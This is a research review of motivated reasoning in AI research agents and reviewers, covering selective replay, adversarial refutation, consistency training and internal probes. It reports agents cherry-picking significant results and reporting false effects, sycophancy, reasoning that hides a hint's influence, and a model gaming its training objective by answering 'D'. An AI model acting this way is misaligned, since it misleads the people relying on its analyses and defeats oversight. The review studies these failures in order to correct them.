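In the immigration example, p was 0.0123, and the copies chose the original analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsets (15.8%) and 32 of 500 others (6.4%). Out of 10,000 datasets in which immigration has no effect, about 123 would give a p-value of 0.0123 or lower by chance, and the agent would report the analysis in about 19 of them. It would also report the analysis in about 632 of the other 9,877. So when the agent reports this analysis, the chance of a p-value that low is 19 in roughly 650, or 0.03, which makes the finding weaker than it looked but still significant.

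The researchers tested the correction with their simulated job programme. The table shows how often each method gave a significant result in 240 replays per dataset.

| True effect on employment | Test chosen in advance | Agent's own p-value | After selective replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% by design | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 6.2 percentage points | 78.8% | 100% | 49.5% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99.0% | 100% | 87.9% |

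With 640 replays, the false-positive rate was 5.1%, close to the intended 5%. The correction removes most false findings but misses many real effects, especially small ones. A researcher who already knows which outcome matters would do better to commit to a test in advance. Selective replay is more useful when the agent has to explore, or when someone receives its finished analysis.

The method rests on several assumptions. The prompt has to stay fixed and can't depend on the data, so the method doesn't cover a user who keeps questioning unwelcome answers. The people, schools or countries in the data must be independent of one another, which excludes most time series. The agent has to describe its analysis accurately, and its tendency to select has to be similar in the smaller subsets and the full dataset. The copies also have to choose the original analysis often enough to count, but in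 19 of the 99 simulated datasets with no effect, none of them chose it.

The correction also applies only to choices that depend on the data. If an agent's prior led it to adjust for doctor's visits in every vaccine study, whatever the data showed, selective replay would not correct the misleading p-value.

Agents selected results in some settings but not in others. One test used data from a 1994 study that surveyed fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. The prompt asked for the "most statistically compelling finding". GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis in 12.6% of favourable subsets and 7.2% of others, which raised its p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose its analysis about equally often in both kinds of subset, and wrote that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 "would overstate the evidence".

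Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the study in 18.7% of its logs, but it showed no significant selection even when the researchers disguised the data. This makes it less likely that the model behaved well only because it recognised the study. In the simulated job programme, however, the same model reported a significant effect in 74% of datasets, although there was none. GPT-6-Luna did the same in all 34 datasets that the researchers made by shuffling who had received the programme in a real workplace wellness trial. A model that refuses to pick results in one task may therefore pick them in another.

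Agents sometimes try to correct for their own searching, with mixed results. In the minimum wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while selective replay gave 0.053. Its count was also unreliable, because other runs of the same task on subsets of the data counted between 6 and 194 tests. Even agents that corrected their p-values rarely reported the correction prominently. In the job programme with no effect, they gave a corrected value in the opening of the report for only 7% to 25% of the significant main findings, depending on the agent.

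### Trying to break a claim

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose that researchers who use agents to analyse existing data should have to publish their best attempt to refute each claim. Serious attempts at refutation used to take too much time, but an agent that can produce an analysis quickly can also search it quickly for weaknesses. Journals would require data and working code, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to refute the main claim.

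To show how easily agents can support opposite conclusions, researchers gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. The first reported that each additional 10 units of vitamin D was associated with a 0.045-point lower depression score (p = 0.0006). The second reported an estimate close to zero (p = 0.855).

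These results conflict less than they seem to. On the same scale, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.06, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's analysis was too imprecise to detect a relationship that small, so it didn't show that the relationship was absent.

An agent told to refute a claim could likewise choose a noisier analysis and report that the effect had disappeared. Balani and Panda also found that models readily raise unjustified doubts about sound results when asked for brutal criticism. To guard against these problems, researchers should apply the same checks to welcome and unwelcome claims and decide in advance what would count as a failure.

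Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, a system built by Huang and colleagues in 2025, as evidence that agents can do this kind of work. Its agents design a series of tests that a hypothesis could fail. POPPER combines the results using e-values, which work like the winnings from a bet against "no effect". If there is no effect, someone who starts with one dollar has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 dollars, however many bets they place. The system can therefore decide after each test whether to stop or continue, and this optional stopping does not raise the false-positive rate. In the comparison that Fa and Culjak cite, POPPER did about as well as bioinformaticians with doctoral-level training, in much less time.

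However, POPPER only reanalyses existing databases, and every analysis of a flawed dataset may share the same flaw. If people who spend more time outdoors have more vitamin D and are also less depressed, a survey that didn't record time outdoors can't show which of the two explains the lower depression. A trial that randomly assigned vitamin D supplements could test the effect of vitamin D separately. Fa and Culjak therefore want agents to design such experiments as well, and to treat their own findings as hypotheses until somebody has run the experiments. They haven't tested whether their standard would reduce false claims.

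## Training models to apply one standard

Hiding or swapping a study's results takes extra work in every review, and most users won't do it. Training could in principle make a model grade methods evenly without this step. The closest training experiments, described below, used multiple-choice questions, ethical dilemmas and forecasts, and none trained a model to judge research methods.

### Where the bias may come from

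The models' prior that alcohol causes throat cancer comes from text and is correct, so training shouldn't remove it. It is unclear why such a belief would lower a grade for sample size. Models may have learned to judge methods this way from people. Their training text includes reviews, online arguments and newspaper columns whose writers mostly objected to findings they disliked, as Mahoney's reviewers did. A model that has learned to predict what a critic would write about an unpopular finding may produce objections for that reason alone. This would explain a double standard without assuming that the model has a motive, but testing it would require training otherwise identical models on different text.

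Publication bias could also give models a general preference for positive results. Lee cites an estimate that researchers never wrote up about two thirds of the null results from experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. Lee also cites a review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations about fluids. Of these, 93% claimed to beat traditional methods, but 79% of those claims relied on comparing the new method with a weak competitor. A model that learned from such papers might be too ready to believe a reported success and to blame a reported failure on the study's methods.

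There is little evidence that models do this, and the low biology estimates that Igoe and colleagues collected count slightly against it. Lee proposes publishing more failures and training models on them. Lee cites a chemistry model that made better predictions after its developers added failed reactions to the training data, but predicting reactions is very different from judging a clinical trial.

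There is better evidence that preference training rewards agreement. An early study by Perez and colleagues reported that language models repeat users' stated views. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people comparing two answers were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's views. Later work by Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that this preference was often strongest where the user was right, which complicates the evidence.

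A user's opinion can also affect which arguments a model considers. According to *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post from an Anthropic research fellowship, models reasoned worse when a user supported a false answer that was easy to justify, and were less likely to mention better but less obvious considerations against it. If the same thing happens when a model reviews a study, a user who hopes the study holds up would get a shorter list of objections, though each objection would be sound.

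Preference training may only strengthen a tendency that pretraining has already produced. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, describe earlier work in which they traced how a hint such as "I believe the answer is B" influences a model's answer. A few attention heads, components that move information between parts of a text, carry much of the hint's influence. They already do so after pretraining, and later training changes when and how strongly they act.

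### A training signal from swapped pairs

A developer could turn the swap test into a training method:

1. A program writes many pairs of invented studies, with the same methods and opposite results.
2. It plants a flaw in both versions of some pairs and leaves the others sound.
3. The model reviews each version in a separate session and rates its methods.
4. The training procedure scores the reviews and adjusts the model to make the better-scoring ones more likely.

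The score could start from a penalty for each pair:

L = (r_A − r_B)² + λ × [(r_A − q)² + (r_B − q)²]

Here r_A and r_B are the model's ratings of the two versions, and q is the known quality of the methods. The first term penalises the gap between the ratings, and the bracketed part penalises inaccuracy. The weight λ sets how much accuracy matters.

The gap penalty is useless by itself, because a model can reduce it to zero by giving every study the same score. Suppose one reading study has 400 students and deserves an 8, and another has only 12 and deserves a 3. Three possible graders would do as follows:

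| Grader | 400 students: paper wins / screens win | 12 students: paper wins / screens win | Average gap penalty | Average inaccuracy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours paper | 8 / 6 | 4 / 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Same score for everything | 5.5 / 5.5 | 5.5 / 5.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Even and roughly accurate | 7.5 / 7.5 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If only the gap counts, the indifferent grader, which ignores the studies, ties with the good one. With λ = 1, the good grader scores 12.5, the biased one 7 and the indifferent one 0.5. A small λ is risky. Below about 0.42, the indifferent grader beats the biased one, so a model that can't reliably tell sound studies from weak ones could improve its score by ignoring the studies.

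The inaccuracy penalty already discourages gaps, because it equals twice the squared error of the average rating plus half the squared gap. The separate gap penalty is useful mainly because it can be computed without q, so a developer can apply it to pairs based on real studies whose quality nobody has established, as long as enough other pairs have a known q.

The developer knows that a study with a planted flaw is worse than the sound version, but not whether it deserves a 3 or a 4. The developer could therefore replace q with a rule that the sound version must score at least, say, two points higher. A model that gives everything the same score would always break this rule.

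Random variation between runs also adds to the penalty. If an unbiased model's ratings have a standard deviation of 1 across runs, the squared gap between two single ratings averages 2. This penalty would push the model towards safe, uniform scores. Averaging eight runs of each version before calculating the gap reduces it to an average of 0.25.

A model might learn to rate both versions 7 while still criticising only the one that favours screens, so the training score should also cover the written objections. The developer could give the model a point for reporting a planted flaw and deduct a point for reporting that flaw in a sound study. If half the studies are flawed, a model that always reports the flaw and one that never does would both average zero.

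Those deductions matter because a reviewer trained without them might raise every conceivable objection to every study. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes a training method that rewarded models for mentioning the considerations in a human-written answer and didn't penalise them for adding others. The method worked very well on its own measure, but it seemed mainly to make models better at brainstorming, without obviously improving their average judgement.

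### Judgements that should change with the result

The gap penalty would do harm if it applied to the whole review. The reader who was 90% sure that paper was better than screens correctly gave the study a 79% chance of being sound if the result favored paper and 46% if it favored screens. Training the model to bring those figures closer together would teach it to ignore a legitimate reason to suspect a hidden fault.

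The developer therefore needs separate ratings, each with its own weight in the gap penalty. When the results are equal and opposite, the ratings of sample size, randomisation and choice of test would get full weight, while the ratings of the result's credibility and the claim's probability of being true would get none. The developer could instead train these last two ratings against outcomes, for example by asking the model how likely a finding is to hold up in a larger existing study that it hasn't seen. The Martingale Score might also serve as a training signal for how beliefs change, although its problems with measuring belief would then affect the training.

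Even a rating of visible methods should sometimes depend on the result, for example when one version of a small study finds no difference and the other finds a clear one. For such pairs, the developer can replace the gap penalty with (r_A − r_B − d)², where d is the difference in ratings that experts think is fair. The experts would have to choose d before seeing the model's ratings. Including some of these pairs would also keep the model from learning that results should never affect a methods rating.

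### Consistency training against sycophancy

The method closest to this proposal is consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer with and without an irrelevant hint. In 2024, Chua and colleagues introduced a version called bias-augmented consistency training. The model first answers a question without the hint. The developer then adds the hint and trains the model to reproduce its original answer. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, training on one kind of hint reduced biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks with that kind of hint, and by an average of 37% with other kinds.

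*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) applied this method to Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared it with one that matches the model's internal activity instead of its words. Both reduced sycophancy equally well. *Position* (2026) argues for training models to be self-consistent and describes sycophancy as failing to behave the same way when only the user's preference changes.

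A developer could adapt the method to research by having the model review a study with the results removed, then training it to give the same ratings and objections when it sees either result. This would need no expert labels, but it would preserve every mistake in the blind review, so a model that approves most weak proposals would learn to approve them consistently.

Gupta and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with four kinds of consistency training. They used 1,213 multiple-choice questions in which a hint always came first. All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less often. On Gemma, two methods removed at least three quarters of the wrong hints' effect, and the other two removed about half.

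But the models hadn't learned to judge whether a hint was right. On questions they couldn't answer unaided, correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The loss for correct hints ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the loss for wrong ones. Using the right answers to choose the training examples preserved more of the benefit of correct hints, but it also left the models more susceptible to wrong ones.

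This indifference is mostly harmless when the model is judging visible features of a study, because the user's hopes aren't evidence about them. It becomes a problem when the user knows something relevant. If a statistician says that the randomisation looks faulty, the model should take that seriously. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues in which training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting good arguments. They also cite research by Ma and colleagues suggesting that suppressing sycophancy can make a model worse at updating when a user has valid reasons.

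The effect of training also depended on where the hint appeared. On a separate set of test questions, all four methods removed at least 80% of the effect of wrong hints when the hint came first. When it came after the answer options, the two methods that act on the model's internal activity removed only 14% to 28%. Similarly, a model trained on papers whose abstracts reveal the result might still be biased when the result first appears in a table, or when the user says at the end of the request which result they hope for. Training with hints in several positions helped when the hint came at the end of the prompt, but halved the benefit for Llama when the hint came first.

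One of the Gemma models learned a shortcut similar to giving every study the same score. After training that rewarded it for giving the hinted answer equally often with and without the hint, it answered "D" to 54% of questions that contained no hint. A model that keeps answering "D" appears to resist hints towards A, B and C. On a stricter measure that accounted for this, the training removed only 18% of the hint's effect just after the answer options and 10% at the end of the prompt.

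Gupta and colleagues also trained models on their own answers without any hints. On Gemma, this reduced following of the trained hint by two thirds as much as the full method did, but on Llama it increased hint-following. Some of the improvement from swapped-pair training could likewise come simply from training on reviews, so a test of it would need a comparison model trained on similar reviews without the swapping.

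Consistency training can even make models more sycophantic. Gupta and colleagues report that this happened when Africa and Mani applied it to models that researchers had already made sycophantic. Its effects also may not last. After 125 steps of further training on harmless instructions, hint-following rose in every model that Gupta and colleagues tested, including the originals. For the Gemma models, the rise was about as large as expected without consistency training.

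### Making the result a useless clue

Counterfactual data augmentation adds edited copies of training examples so that an irrelevant feature no longer predicts the right answer. Suppose most of the studies in a training set that find vaccines harmful also have poor methods. A model trained on their methods ratings could do well by giving a low rating to any study with that conclusion. If the developer adds a copy of each study with the result reversed and the methods rating unchanged, the conclusion no longer predicts the rating, and the model has to rely on the methods.

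Unlike plain consistency training, this method gives every copy a correct rating, so a model can't succeed just by rating them all the same. But the ratings must be reliable. If the original reviewers marked a study down because they disliked its conclusion, copying their rating to the reversed version would leave both versions rated too low.

The nearest test that Gupta and colleagues describe is a 2026 experiment by a team led by Qian Wang, which used reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model received hints that were right half the time, and training rewarded the correct answer whether the hint was right or wrong. The model kept its performance when the hint was correct. That is encouraging, because the models in Gupta and colleagues' own experiments, where hints were wrong in about 80% of training questions,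 lost much of the benefit of correct hints. But the balance of right and wrong hints may not explain the difference, because the two experiments also used different models and training methods.

### Will the training carry over?

A model could learn to grade made-up studies of reading evenly and still recheck only the unwelcome results when it analyses data. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* gives some reason to expect this. It divides failures of truth-seeking into seven kinds, including confirmation bias, sycophancy and inconsistent beliefs. In its experiments, training a model on one measure was useless or harmful for its performance on another about half the time.

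The same post reports that when the researchers varied the models' general instructions, forecasting accuracy did not correlate with accuracy at academic review. Rewarding accurate probabilities did improve forecasts, and it made models more willing to give answers that might offend. But combining that reward with the one for mentioning more considerations worked poorly, although the two seemed complementary. The post describes its results as a starting point, not as conclusive.

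Explaining the reason for a rule may help a model apply it in new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. In one test where the models faced fictional dilemmas themselves, their misbehaviour fell to about zero, even though they had been trained as advisers. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits.

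To train a model to judge research methods consistently, a developer might combine pairs of studies that differ only in their conclusions with written explanations of why reversing a result doesn't make a sample too small. The model could also practise advising a scientist who wants to drop inconvenient data. It isn't yet known whether good ethical advice and good statistical judgement generalise in the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol kept to one analytical rule in Yang's medical experiments, which suggests that models can be consistent, but we can't tell from those experiments which part of its training made it so.

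The final test should therefore use topics, roles and flaws that were not in the training data. A model trained on thousands of swapped pairs may also detect a swap test, so the test should include realistic papers and long analyses as well as neat pairs of abstracts.

### False balance

A developer who wants a model to judge both sides of a question by the same standard could easily reward it for giving both sides the same average rating instead. Suppose eight large, careful studies find a vaccine harmless and two tiny ones find it harmful. If the large studies deserve an 8 for methods and the tiny ones a 3, a fair reviewer will give the two sides averages of 8 and 3. The averages should differ in this case, even though reversing any one study's result shouldn't change its rating.

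The gap penalty should therefore apply only within a pair of studies with the same methods. Penalising the difference between the average ratings of "harmful" and "harmless" studies would train the model to overrate weak research on the less popular side. Training should also include collections of studies in which the evidence clearly favours one side, and reward the model for concluding that it does. Otherwise, a model could pass every swap test and still present a settled question as open.

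Training a model to ignore results could also make it worse at doubting absurd findings, which models already do badly. The models that Mo and colleagues tested often accepted medical trials of toasters and poisons. A model should grade the design of an absurd trial on its merits but still use what it knows to doubt the finding.

### What developers say they want

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The company uses the document in training and expects to revise it. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should avoid "biased or motivated reasoning" and hold "convenient conclusions to the same (and ideally higher) standards of scrutiny as inconvenient ones". The section on honesty also includes "refusing to deceive yourself" as part of tracking the truth.

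Several of its other requirements would rule out much of the bias. Claude should express no more and no less confidence than it has, avoid sycophancy and tell people things they may not want to hear. It also shouldn't create a false impression through selective emphasis, for example by leaving analyses that went the other way out of a report. But a reviewer can follow most of these rules and still search harder for faults in one version of a study, because every fault it reports may be real. None of the rules directly requires Claude to hold welcome and unwelcome findings to the same standard.

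The document is also relevant when a user wants to "show that" hospital mergers raise prices. It distinguishes sincere statements from performances, such as persuasive essays, that both Claude and the user know don't express Claude's own view. So it could be acceptable for Claude to argue the user's case, but not to present a convenient estimate as the honest result of an analysis.

Askell and colleagues also guard against false balance to some extent, by asking for multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus and for factual accuracy on politically sensitive topics. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec contains a rule closer to a swap test. Under this rule, the factual content of an answer to an objective question shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. The rule covers the influence of the user's wishes but not that of the model's own prior.

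These documents describe how models are meant to behave. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as they describe, so only tests can show whether a given model behaves as intended.

### Signs of rationalisation inside a model

A model's written reasoning may not mention what influenced its answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) therefore looked for signs of rationalisation in the internal activity of three small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint came from a supposed expert, an earlier answer attributed to the model or a hidden label. The researchers classed a model's reasoning as motivated if it switched to the hinted answer, and as aligned if it would have chosen that answer anyway.

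They then trained a probe, a separate program that predicts these classes from the model's internal numbers. They left out cases in which the written reasoning mentioned the hint. The probe made useful predictions before the model wrote any reasoning. Given one motivated case and one other case, it ranked the motivated one as more likely to be motivated 65% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, questions and hint, compared with 50% for guessing.

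After the model had finished reasoning, a probe distinguished motivated from aligned answers better than GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did by reading the full reasoning. In one example, a probe identified the hinted option almost perfectly when Qwen3-8B began to reason. The probe's accuracy fell nearly to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end, although the reasoning never mentioned the hint. This is consistent with the model returning to the hint as it settled on an answer.

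The word "motivated" fits some of these cases only loosely. The labels mark answers that changed because of a hint, whether or not the change was reasonable. An expert's opinion is evidence, so a model that is unsure may reasonably adopt it, though it should say so.

This could be done more cleanly with judgements of research methods. A researcher could record a model's internal activity as it reads a study that favours screens, and label the case by whether the model rates the visible methods lower than it did without the results. A lower rating would be a real error, since the result is not evidence about the number of students. Mirtaheri and Belkin note that their findings may not transfer beyond multiple-choice questions with explicit hints, so the probe would need new training data and tests.

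A working probe could help check whether training had removed the bias or only changed the ratings. Gupta and colleagues ran a similar check by resetting the attention heads that carry hints, giving them the values they had without a hint. This corrected 60% to 91% of the hint-related errors that remained after consistency training, so the models still used those heads when they erred. A developer who wants to rely on a probe as a check should keep it out of training, because a model penalized for the probe's warnings might learn to keep the bias in a form that the probe can't detect.
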